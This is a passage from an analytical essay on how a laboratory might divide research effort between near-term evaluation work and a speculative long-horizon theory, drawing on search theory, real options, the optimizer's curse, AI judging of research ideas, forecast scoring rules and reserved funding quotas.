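The last row contains the number that decides the order. A project's reservation price is the guaranteed reward that would be exactly as good as paying to develop the project with that reward to fall back on. Weitzman proved that the searcher should always try the project with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of everything untried. For a project that costs *c* and pays *R* with probability *p*, ignoring interest, the price is

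(*pR* − *c*) / *p*.

The reservation price is the expected net gain divided by the chance of success. If two projects each have an expected net gain of 5, one that is certain to succeed has a reservation price of 5 and one with a 10% chance has a reservation price of 50, so the searcher tries the riskier one first. Making a project's bad outcomes worse doesn't change its place in the order, provided they stay below the reservation price and the average of the good ones stays the same, because the searcher wouldn't use those results anyway.

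If A and B were rival answers to one question, B should go first even at *q* = 0.10. Starting with B and turning to A if B fails would be worth 5.75, compared with 5.25 for starting with A and then trying B. At *q* = 0.20, the values are 8.5 and 7.5. B's side has the advantage because if B succeeds, it saves the 10 months that A requires.

But the laboratory would use both an extended test for false statements and a theory of how behaviour carries over, so A and B aren't rivals in this sense. B's debater has an incentive to describe them as alternatives, and the judge can check that claim with the same test that identifies duplicates on the list.

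The rule also assumes that the projects' results are independent, that the searcher develops one project at a time and finishes whatever it starts, and that rewards arrive only at the end of the search. Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't generalise easily. If the department had time to develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. If a cheap, safe project produced benefits while the search continued, it might be better to develop it first, which could help A. Results that reveal something about other projects could help B. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extends the reservation-price rule to many kinds of learning during the search. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take a project without investigating it first, as a laboratory does when it skips a pilot, and shows that both the order and the stopping rule can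 change.

### Stopping partway

A laboratory can abandon a project halfway, which Weitzman's searcher can't do. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies a project with many stages, such as building a prototype and then developing one component after another. The sponsor can stop at any point, but the project produces a benefit only if it is finished.

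Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the current estimate of the final benefit, and *σ* its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The sponsor should continue if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*],

where *Y* is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The right-hand side is the average of those values of *Y* that are at least *μ*.

Suppose finishing costs 20 and the expected benefit is only 10. Under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, the sponsor would stop. That is the right choice if *σ* is 10, because the right-hand side is then about 15. But if *σ* is 20, the right-hand side is about 23, and the sponsor should continue. Greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but the sponsor can avoid the bad ones by stopping. When *σ* is more than about 1.25 times *C*, continuing can be worthwhile even if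 the expected benefit is slightly below zero.

Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a seismic test before drilling for oil. A company might expect to lose money by drilling at a site, yet still be right to pay for the test, because it will drill only if the result is good.

The formula assumes that the estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution, that its standard deviation falls in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the sponsor reviews the project continuously. B fits these assumptions poorly because it yields either 100 or nothing, and a single pilot moves its overall chance of success from 10% to either 50% or zero. The formula therefore can't produce a figure for B, although the reason for valuing uncertainty still applies.

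The second assumption matters most in a debate. Roberts and Weitzman also considered projects whose early stages remove most of the uncertainty at little cost, as wind-tunnel tests on small models do for a new aircraft. A sponsor should be very willing to start a large project like this. If most of the uncertainty remains until late, the sponsor should start a large project only if its expected benefit comes close to covering its whole cost. So B's debater can't just say that the outcome is highly uncertain. If B's pilot revealed nothing, the payoff would be just as uncertain, but B would be worth −12 at *q* = 0.2 and the laboratory should not pursue it.

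Research should also begin with the stages that give the most information for the resources they use. Suppose B depends on two premises, one with a 50% chance of being true and the other with a 16% chance, and that testing each takes 2 months. Testing the less likely premise first takes 2.3 months on average to reject B or confirm both premises, compared with 3 months in the other order. B's debater would prefer to start with the safer premise, because a successful pilot looks good, so the opponent should be able to challenge the order of the tests.

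### Exploration bonuses

Computer scientists and statisticians study a similar problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, known as bandits. Each play brings in money and gives some information about how good the machine is. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better.

The statistician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, the gambler can give each machine a score that depends on that machine alone, then play the one with the highest score. This score, called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per play that would be as attractive as the chance to play that machine and stop at any time. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, presents Weitzman's boxes in the same lecture as the index, with occupations in place of technologies.

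For example, suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise never pays. One play settles which kind it is. If the gambler values a payment in the next period at 90% of the same payment now, the index is

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The gambler should try this machine before one that always pays 0.5. If there were only one play left, the machine would be worth just 0.1. The extra 0.43 is an exploration bonus, which exists because the gambler can keep playing the machine if it turns out to pay well.

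A common approximation, for payments between 0 and 1, adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to each machine's average payment and plays the machine with the highest total. Here *t* is the total number of plays so far and *n* is the number on that machine. After 60 months of work on A and 2 on B, A's bonus would be 0.37 and B's would be 2.03. If A had paid 0.5 a month on average and B nothing, the next 10 months would go to B even if it still paid nothing.

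This is a poor way to allocate research staff. A month of theory seldom produces a measurable result, so B could look unpromising while making normal progress. A team that loses its funding may also break up, whereas a slot machine doesn't change when nobody plays it. And because the approximate bonus depends only on how often the gambler has tried an option, a promising theory and a hopeless one would get the same help if they had been tried equally often.

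The idea from bandit problems that information is worth more if the laboratory can use it repeatedly is still useful in a debate. B's side may fairly claim extra value if a successful theory would guide ten later projects, but it should have to name those projects.

### When failed projects continue

Every calculation so far assumes that the laboratory stops when it should. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that organisations often don't. In business research, a "real option" is an investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. The idea comes from finance, where the holder of a share option can watch the share's public price and let the option expire. The holder can't change the share's value, and the expiry date is fixed.

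Research has none of these features. After a disappointing result, a team can always propose another method or redefine its goal around another use. Nobody can prove that the original idea would never have worked, because a failed experiment shows only that these people didn't succeed in this time with these methods. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

The people involved also have different interests. Ending one of twenty projects is a minor decision for an executive, but it may be a serious setback for the project's manager, who may not know what else the company could do with the money. Employees at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but that continued anyway. Extending the deadline makes the problem worse, because the standard calculation gives a longer option a higher value and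 the lack of a firm date leaves more room to negotiate.

For B, the effect is easy to calculate. At *q* = 0.2, 80% of pilots fail. If a fraction *f* of those failures still receives the full 20 months, the staged plan is worth

4 − 0.8 × 20 × *f* = 4 − 16*f*.

The gain falls to zero when *f* is 0.25, so a laboratory that fully funds a quarter of its failed pilots would do just as well to run no pilots. B loses its advantage over A much sooner, because its gain per expected month falls below A's 0.5 when the laboratory continues with about 4% of failed pilots.

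The laboratory may be right to finish a programme that it would not have started with the same chance of success, because money already spent no longer counts as a cost. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes this as "rational escalation". Before B's full programme begins, spending 20 months on a possible payoff of 100 requires at least a 20% chance of success. After 15 months, the remaining 5 require only a 5% chance. But if the team always says that it needs 5 more months, the laboratory could approve each request for a sensible reason and still spend far more than B is worth.

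Adner and Levinthal recommend strict deadlines, milestones and a narrow goal, and accept that these measures will waste some unexpected discoveries. In a reply published the same year, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that this would waste too much. They argue that an organisation can shrink, enlarge or redirect a project as well as abandon it. Criteria written at the start reflect what people knew then, they add, and the project may prove them wrong. They compare research to a voyage up an unmapped river in search of gold. The captain can't set every change of course in advance, and may find the gold somewhere that requires a railway instead of a ship.

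They also say that organisations have other ways to end projects, such as changing the project's leader, publishing a spending limit, making failure less damaging to careers, and having different people start and evaluate the work. In one case, a company planned a large investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. With advice from McGrath, the team instead took on small paid jobs for early customers. The company later shut down the separate venture and used the work to support an existing business. This was easier because the company had spent less.

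Adner and Levinthal's *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) answers that such replies treat a strategic choice as only a problem of implementation. An organisation that makes projects easy to end will lose some of the discoveries from those projects, whichever management techniques it uses.

Suppose 10% of B's failed pilots reveal a different idea with a net value of 30 months. A rule that bans all follow-up would lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 months of expected value. Letting every failed team continue for 20 months to look for such an idea would take an average of 0.8 × 20 = 16 months. A reasonable compromise is to end B's funding when the pilot fails, but let the new idea enter the next debate as a separate proposal with its own pilot. Some teams would break up while they waited, so the laboratory would still lose part of the 2.4 months.

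There is some evidence that funders can stop projects. The US agency ARPA-E, which funds risky energy research, lets its staff end projects or change their budgets and timelines. Its managers can end a stalled project quickly, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. However, changing a timeline often isn't the same as firmly stopping a project, and few funders give their staff this much control.

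Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that companies that drop projects during development ran more projects, and tended to make funding decisions in sequence, employ managers for the whole portfolio and reward people for ending projects efficiently. Running more projects probably makes it easier to see other uses for the money. In *Real Options Logic Revisited*, making decisions in sequence went with higher sales of new products, but starting with a small commitment had no direct effect on its own. These are associations, which may arise simply because better-run companies do all of these things. Still, they suggest that a small pilot is of little use without a real decision after it.

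### The form a debater should fill in

Each side can claim option value by completing a short form before the debate. For B, it might contain the following.

| Entry | What B's side writes | How a debater could inflate the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot cost | 2 researcher-months, including help from other teams | Leave out borrowed staff and computing time |
| Milestone | A theory built on small models cuts the prediction error for a larger one by at least 20%, compared with a simple guess | Choose a target that a wrong theory would often reach |
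| Date | Four months after the start | Set a late date, which gives the team more chances to reach the target by luck |
| Stopping rule | If B misses the milestone, its funding ends and it can return only as a new proposal | Promise a "review" instead of a stop |
| Decision that would change | Whether to spend 20 months on the full programme | Name a decision that the laboratory would make in the same way regardless |

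The form also needs the numbers in the decision tree: *q*, the cost of the full programme, its chance of success after a good pilot, and its payoff. The organisers should supply the share of failed pilots that the laboratory has continued in the past, because both debaters have a reason to misstate it. A laboratory without such records could use a cautious figure such as 10%.

One wrong entry can change the result. Each row below starts from the original figures at *q* = 0.2 and changes one of them.

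| Change | Value of B | Gain per expected month (A: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| *q* is 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| The pilot takes 4 months | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| The full programme takes 30 months | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| The payoff is 80 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| The full programme works 40% of the time | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| One in ten failed pilots continues | 2.4 | 0.32 |

B falls behind A in every case. Small exaggerations also compound. If B's side overstates the payoff, the programme's chance of success and *q* by 20% each, the plan's true value is about 0.5 instead of 4. The judge should therefore see the result for a range of figures, and can discount estimates that tend to be too high.

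The payoff and the programme's chance of success are the easiest numbers to inflate, since nobody can check either until long after the debate. The pilot will provide some evidence about *q* within months, but a single failure would be compatible with a *q* of either 10% or 20%. B's side could also cheat less obviously by proposing a soft milestone. If a quarter of wrong theories would pass it, the laboratory would pay for the full programme just as often as if it ignored a quarter of its failures, and B would again be worth nothing. A's side may instead ask for a milestone so strict that even a correct theory would often miss it. If half of the correct theories failed, *q* would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. As with a refuting result, both sides should state in advance how likely correct and wrong theories are to pass.

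Somebody other than B's team and its advocate should decide whether B has met the milestone. The organisers can name this person on the form. They can also specify where the staff will go if the pilot fails, which gives another team a reason to insist that it be stopped. Changes to the milestone should require a new debate, even if B's money comes from a protected budget.

A should fill in the same form, because evaluations can have option value too. A might begin with a one-month check on whether its test predicts how models behave in ordinary use, and stop if it doesn't. If a side can't name a decision that its pilot would change, the judge should give it no credit for option value and compare the full programme's expected benefit with its cost.

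## Checking claims of large upside

The payoff on B's form is easy to inflate. Even if every debater were honest, the winning claim would probably be too high, because a judge who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is high partly by luck.

### Why the winning estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each one's value is right on average, with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment rises to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

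The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. When the three true values are one unit apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in a correction that an error in their simulation had made several figures too low.

Picking among three worthless options does no harm beyond disappointment, but when some estimates are noisier than others, a judge is also more likely to pick a worse option over a better one. Suppose A is worth 5 units and B is worth nothing. If both estimates have an error of 2.5 (again a standard deviation), B's estimate will be higher about 8% of the time. If B's error is 15 instead, that rises to about 37%. Estimates for long-horizon work are usually noisier, so a judge who takes every claim at face value will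 often fund long-horizon work that is worth nothing.

### Moving each claim towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each claim with what the judge would have expected before hearing it, known as the prior. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage, because it moves an uncertain estimate towards the average of similar cases. If similar projects have an average value of *m* with a standard deviation of *s*, and the claim has an error of *e*, the adjusted value is

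*m* + (claim − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

This assumes that the projects' values and the errors are normally distributed. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 5, B's side claims 30, and A's side claims 10.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value | 10 | 30 |
| Error in the claim | 2.5 | 15 |
| Share of the claim's distance from the average that the judge keeps | 80% | 10% |
| Adjusted value | 9 | 7.5 |
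| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 2.2 | 4.7 |

B's claim was three times as large as A's, but A now has the higher adjusted value. If the prior is right, the adjusted values are correct on average, even for the option the judge picks, so the judge is no longer disappointed on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that shrinkage loses this guarantee if the prior is wrong. In this example, the result depends heavily on *s*. If projects vary more than the judge assumed, a claim of 30 is less surprising and deserves more trust. B is worth more than A once *s* is above about 7. If *s* is 15, B is worth 17.5 and A about 9.9.

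The shape of the prior also matters. Suppose 96% of projects are worth 4 units and the other 4% are worth 29.5. The average and standard deviation are still about 5, but the claim of 30 shrinks to 8.0 and the claim of 10 to 4.0, so B wins. Real projects don't fall into two groups this neatly. Still, if most speculative research produces little and a small part produces a great deal, the formula above will shrink large claims too much.

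The prior therefore needs the same protection as the staff count. B's debater will compare B with famous breakthroughs, and A's debater will compare it with failed theories. The organisers should choose the comparison group before they assign sides, and include abandoned projects. They could also estimate *m* and *s* from the competing options themselves, using a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back at Smith and Winkler's paper, says that they used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. This method would work poorly for a laboratory with only five directions, because five values give a very rough idea of how much projects vary.

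Shrinkage also corrects only for honest errors. Once B's debater knows that the judge keeps 10% of the distance from the average, it can claim 45 instead of 30 and match A. Understating the error is even more effective. If the debater reports an error of 5, the judge keeps half of the distance and values B at 17.5. Debaters therefore shouldn't supply their own error figures. The organisers can estimate them by comparing what each kind of project promised in past proposals with what it delivered. If proposals of B's kind have typically promised twice what they delivered, the judge should halve the claim before shrinking it.

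### An objection from the neglected side

B's supporters could object that shrinkage brings back the preference for legible work. A's estimate is precise largely because the laboratory has already spent 60 months on evaluations. If both sides claimed 20, shrinkage would reduce A's estimate to 17 and B's to 6.5, even if the two directions were equally good. The judge would then be rewarding past funding again.

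This is partly true. Shrinkage raises low estimates for speculative work, so a claim of zero would become 4.5 for B and 1 for A. But B's case rests on a large upside, and shrinkage lowers large claims the most. The judge can't fix this by exempting B from the adjustment, because then the noisiest claims would win.

A better reply is that the judge has two decisions to make, and the adjusted value settles only which direction deserves a full programme on present knowledge. Here that is A, by 9 to 7.5. Whether to find out more about B depends on the remaining uncertainty about its value, which is large. Given the figures in the table, there is still about a 39% chance that B is worth more than A.

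Suppose a pilot would produce a new estimate of B with an error of 5 instead of 15. If that estimate came out above about 10.7, which would happen about a third of the time, B's adjusted value would pass 9 and the laboratory should switch to B. Averaged over all possible results, the option to switch is worth about 0.7 units, so the laboratory should run the pilot if it costs less than that. Choosing the full programme for B straight away would lose 1.5 units on average. If the laboratory already knew B was worth exactly 7.5, the pilot would be worth nothing.

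So B's debater can use the uncertainty to ask for a pilot, but not for a programme. A's debater can reply that the pilot is too expensive or wouldn't be informative enough, and those objections are easier to argue about than whether B is worth 30.

### Whether judges can recognise ambition

Another way to help speculative work would be to add a bonus to the scores of ambitious proposals. This would help only if the judge can tell a promising ambitious idea from one that merely sounds ambitious, and recent studies of research ideas give little reason to think it can.

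*HindSight*, a study from March 2026, tested 200 ideas that the language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote on ten topics in AI. For half of the ideas, the model could search papers published before June 2023. For the rest, it received only the name of a topic. The study then looked for similar work among 27,589 papers that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea with no close match scored zero. Any other idea received the score of its most successful match, based 60% on citations and 40% on whether a leading conference had accepted the paper.

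Ideas written with a literature search matched at least one later paper 81% of the time, compared with 42% for ideas written without one. Their average score was also higher, at 0.297 against 0.119. But an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, gave both groups almost the same score for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), and rated the ideas written without a search as more novel and likely to have more impact.

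Among the 100 ideas written with a search, those that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The correlation with score was about −0.22 for expected impact and +0.25 for feasibility. None of these correlations was statistically significant among the other 100 ideas. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of many agents, but the proposal was too broad to match any paper. A narrower idea for making image generators more efficient received a below-average 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations.

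The measure favours conventional work over neglected directions like B, because an idea scores well only if other researchers soon published something similar. *HindSight* notes that a score of zero may only mean that nobody pursued the idea within 30 months. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers that the model's ideas were supposed to anticipate. The study is better evidence that the judge rewarded vagueness than that novel ideas are bad.

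A more direct test is to carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them.

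| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure at first, but their scores then fell significantly more. Their final scores were lower, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

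Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea accordingly. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power or lacked a fair comparison. Some AI ideas also included work that was too expensive to carry out. Reviewers were impressed by one idea's plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six of the AI ideas, but excluding all six didn't change the main result.

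The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. For the AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after the ideas were tried was −0.32, so the most exciting proposals did slightly worse, if anything. With 24 ideas, this could easily be chance. For the human ideas, the correlation was also weak, at 0.21. Si and colleagues tested only prompting methods that people could try within three months, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old, so we can't tell from their study how a ten-year theory would fare or how large the gap would be for current models.

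AI judges also have trouble recognizing the most novel ideas. *Think-Probe-Respond* asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with those of experts. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. Five of the six never correctly identified an idea that the experts had rated 1 or 5, and the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, did so only occasionally.

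The models' written reasons were much better than their ratings. They mentioned between 61% and 80% of the points that experts had made about what was old and new in each idea, which suggests that they recognised more than their ratings showed. In the same study, a small classifier trained to predict the experts' rating from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning beat the best alternative by about 22% on average. It also identified more of the extreme cases, though accuracy remained low. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to outsiders.

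Basing a bonus on the judge's novelty score would therefore be a mistake. If most proposals get a 3 or a 4, the bonus would often depend on a one-point difference that means little. Where judges do separate ideas more clearly, they may be rewarding broad language, which debaters would soon learn to supply. Ambitious research may still be a good investment, but a judge's impression of ambition is a poor way to identify which ambitious proposals are worthwhile.

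The judge's written reasons may be more useful than its rating. The organisers could leave out the rating and ask an AI judge which earlier work a proposal overlaps with and what the proposal adds, then have a person check the answer. They could also keep separate records for proposals written by people and by AI systems, since the two kinds' scores fell by such different amounts once people tried them. The optimizer's curse alone can't explain that difference, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas to researchers at random instead of picking the highest-scoring ones. When AI debaters write both sides' proposals, the judge should discount both.

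Rewriting can also raise a proposal's score without any new evidence. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. The judge, who saw only the text, preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to look up related papers didn't prevent this. Nobody tried the rewrites, so some may have been better. But a funder should want to know which version has been tested, so a proposal should list what its supporters have tried and how each result changed the plan.

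### Paying for forecasts that come true

If a judge can't recognise a good long shot from its description, the organisers can discourage exaggeration by tying the debater's reward to a later result. For an AI debater, this could be a reward in training or a rating that determines whether the organisers use the debater again.

One method comes from prediction markets, where people forecast an event and earn money for improving on the previous forecast. Applied to a debate, the judge states the probability that B will reach its milestone, listens to B's debater, and states it again. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Under a logarithmic score, the debater receives

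ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 1.10

if B reaches the milestone, and

ln(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ −0.25

if it doesn't. A debater earns the most on average by moving the judge to the probability that it believes itself. The table shows what happens if the debater privately thinks that B has a 20% chance.

| Judge's final probability | Pay if B reaches the milestone | Pay if B misses it | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
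| 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | −0.59 | −0.15 |

A's debater can earn money from the same milestone. If it lowers the judge's probability from 0.3 back to 0.15, it gains 0.19 if B misses and loses 0.69 if B succeeds. The total paid to both sides depends only on the judge's first and last probabilities, so the organisers don't pay more for a longer debate. If the judge starts at 0.1, the organisers owe at most 2.3 units in total.

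The score encourages honesty only if the debater doesn't also care who gets the money. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) leaves such outside interests out of its model, but an ordinary debater is rewarded for winning. In the table, a debater who pushes the judge to 0.5 instead of 0.2 loses about 0.19 units on average. If a probability of 0.5 would secure the funding, and winning is worth more than 0.19 units to the debater, the debater gains by exaggerating. The organisers can remove the reward for winning or increase the milestone payments. Multiplying the payments by ten would raise the average loss from this exaggeration to about 1.9 units.

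Debaters could still earn money without telling the judge anything useful. The first speaker might be paid for mentioning a fact everyone in the field knows, so the judge should read the background statements before giving the first probability. Debaters who speak several times could also mislead the other side early and profit from correcting the mistake later, as Chen and colleagues point out for markets. Having each side write one scored statement without seeing the other's would prevent this.

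The rule also doesn't check the final payoff. B's milestone is a better prediction about a larger model, due within four months, and reaching it doesn't show that the whole theory is worth 100 months of work. Rewarding milestones can keep claims about the pilot realistic, but the judge still has to discount the claimed payoff, at least until the laboratory has a record of what followed from successful pilots.

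### Directions that nobody funds

Suppose A's debater persuades the judge that B has almost no chance, and the laboratory rejects B. B's milestone then never comes due, so nobody can show that the debater was wrong, and the debater faces no penalty under milestone pay.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The current forecasts are a 60% chance of finishing on time for the first developer and 80% for the second. An expert agrees with the second forecast but thinks the first developer's chance is 70%. If the expert says so, the manager still hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because nobody tests the improved forecast. The expert earns more by falsely claiming that the second developer's chance is below 70%. The manager then hires the first developer, who is less likely to finish on time,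 and the expert is paid for correcting the first forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson originally proposed voiding the forecasts for rejected options, but this leaves the incentive in place. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can remove it in a market if the decision-maker gives any option a zero chance. If every option has some chance, the organisers can remove the incentive by dividing each payment by that option's chance of being chosen.

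For example, suppose the judge gives B a 30% chance of reaching its milestone, while A's debater privately puts it at 20%. By exaggerating, the debater could push the judge's estimate down to 5%. The laboratory has promised to run B's pilot with 5% probability even if B loses. If the draw picks B, the organisers multiply the debater's score by 1/0.05 = 20. The debater then gains 6.1 units if B misses the milestone and loses 35.8 if B reaches it. Averaged over the draw and the result, the debater loses 0.11 units by exaggerating, the same as if the laboratory always tested B. If the debater instead argued honestly and moved the judge to 20%, it would gain a little under 0.03 units on average.

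*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know won't be marked. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more when they are, students have a reason to work on all of them.

The drawback is the size of the payments. If B's chance in the draw were 1% instead of 5%, the possible loss for A's debater would be about 179 units. The amount the organisers might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the probabilities to fit the budget. If the organisers can pay at most 6.1 units for a correct forecast about B in this example, B needs at least a 5% chance, and the preferred direction can receive the remaining probability.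 Using such payments to train an AI debater could also be difficult, because the reward would be zero in most debates and enormous in a few.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that people would believe the promise. A manager who knows which developer is better will be tempted to ignore the draw, and an expert who expects this has no reason to be honest. A laboratory could make its promise more credible by setting the money aside beforehand and having an outsider run the draw in public. Using the draw only for pilots would also help. With the earlier figures, a 5% chance of a two-month pilot takes 0.1 researcher-months on average, compared with 1.1 for a 5% chance of all 22 months. If the laboratory already allocates part of a reserved quota by lottery, the same draw could serve both purposes.

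A laboratory that won't accept random funding could ask a single adviser for a recommendation and offer a share of the eventual benefit. The adviser then wants the same result as the laboratory, so the laboratory can follow the advice without a random draw. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value, but only with one adviser. The share also gives the adviser no reason to describe the rejected options accurately. For B, it might take ten years to pay out, and an adviser who can't wait that long would have a reason to recommend A.

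## Reserving a share of the budget for long-horizon work

Better advocates and more honest forecasts may improve the debate, but a biased judge still makes the decision. A quota reserved for long-horizon work removes part of the budget from that judge's control. Even if the judge still believes direction B is a poor bet, the quota limits how much B can lose because of that belief.

Expert reviewers of research proposals seem to have the same bias. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises several studies in which novel proposals or novel scientists received lower ratings. At the European Research Council, applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win funding, even if their papers were highly cited.

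To set up a quota, the laboratory has to decide how large the quota should be, who determines which projects are eligible, how to choose among them, what happens to unspent months, and when a project must leave.

### How much to reserve

Suppose the laboratory has 100 researcher-months, and the judge always gives 5 of them to long-horizon work, with 2 going to B and 3 to other long-horizon projects. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, with the values of *k* adding up to 100, the best share for long-horizon work might be 20 months or only 5, and nobody knows which. The table shows how much value the laboratory would lose compared with the best division.

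| Months reserved | Loss if long-horizon work deserves 20 months | Loss if it deserves 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 12.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 9.4 |

If the two cases are equally likely, a quota of 12.5 months is best. It loses 2.7 units on average, compared with 7.0 without a quota. On this curve, the best quota is the average of the shares that long-horizon work might deserve, weighted by their probabilities. The size doesn't have to be exact, since 10 months would do almost as well, and even 20 would be better than no quota.

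Allowing people to spend money on risky work is much weaker than reserving money for it. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research, in which staff could award up to $200,000 for up to two years without outside review. The rules let them commit 5% of the agency's funds to these grants, but *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reports that a 2001 review found they were using about 0.6%. If the laboratory's managers were allowed to spend 20 months on long-horizon work and used the same fraction of that allowance, they would spend only 2.4 months.

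Wagner and Alexander suggest that NSF may not have rewarded its staff for taking risks. An official may have to explain the failure of a strange project they approved, but is unlikely to be asked about one they turned down. In a funding Q&A, NSF says it has no specific budget target for transformative research, although it supports such work through programmes including a successor to the small grants.

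Even a separate fund can be suspended when money is short. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives small two-year grants to high-risk research. It spends around €3 million on each call for proposals, but held none in 2023 because it lacked the budget (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*). To guard against this, the laboratory could fix its quota for three years at a time, but it then couldn't move the people covered by the quota if something more urgent came up.

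### Deciding what qualifies

Researchers' own descriptions are a poor test of eligibility. In the Austrian programme, 86% of the funded applicants strongly agreed that their project was novel or unconventional, but so did 84% of the unfunded ones. Wagner and Alexander also concluded that officials couldn't rely on applicants to say whether their work might be transformative. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, and some don't realise how important their idea could be.

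The rule should therefore depend on when people can check the results, not on how ambitious the proposal sounds. Debaters could still relabel ordinary work so that it qualifies. For example, A's debater could present the four-month extension of the test for false statements as the foundation of a ten-year science of machine honesty. B's pilot also lasts four months, so the length of the next stage doesn't distinguish the two proposals.

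One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the laboratory would still fund the proposal without its distant goal. It would fund A's extension, which is useful without any ten-year science, so that work is ordinary. It wouldn't fund B's pilot if there were no theory to develop afterwards. This test will exclude some long-horizon programmes that produce useful results along the way, but those have a better chance in the ordinary debate.

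Someone with no stake in the result should apply the test before the judge hears any arguments. Other applicants to the quota can help catch relabelled projects, since each one takes months they could have received. They will also be tempted to challenge rivals whose projects are genuinely long-horizon, so each applicant could get one challenge per round and keep it only if it succeeds. Checking projects and hearing challenges takes time, which is hard to justify for a quota of only a few months.

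### What the laboratory really gains

Relabelling can leave a large quota with very little effect. Suppose the laboratory reserves 20 months, but half go to relabelled work. That leaves 10 months of real long-horizon work, only 5 more than before the quota existed.

In general, if the laboratory reserves *R* months, a fraction *s* goes to relabelled work and long-horizon work previously had *b* months, the gain is

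*R*(1 − *s*) − *b*.

With *R* = 20 and *b* = 5, the gain falls to zero when *s* reaches 75%. Above that, long-horizon work gets less than before, even though the official figures show four times as much.

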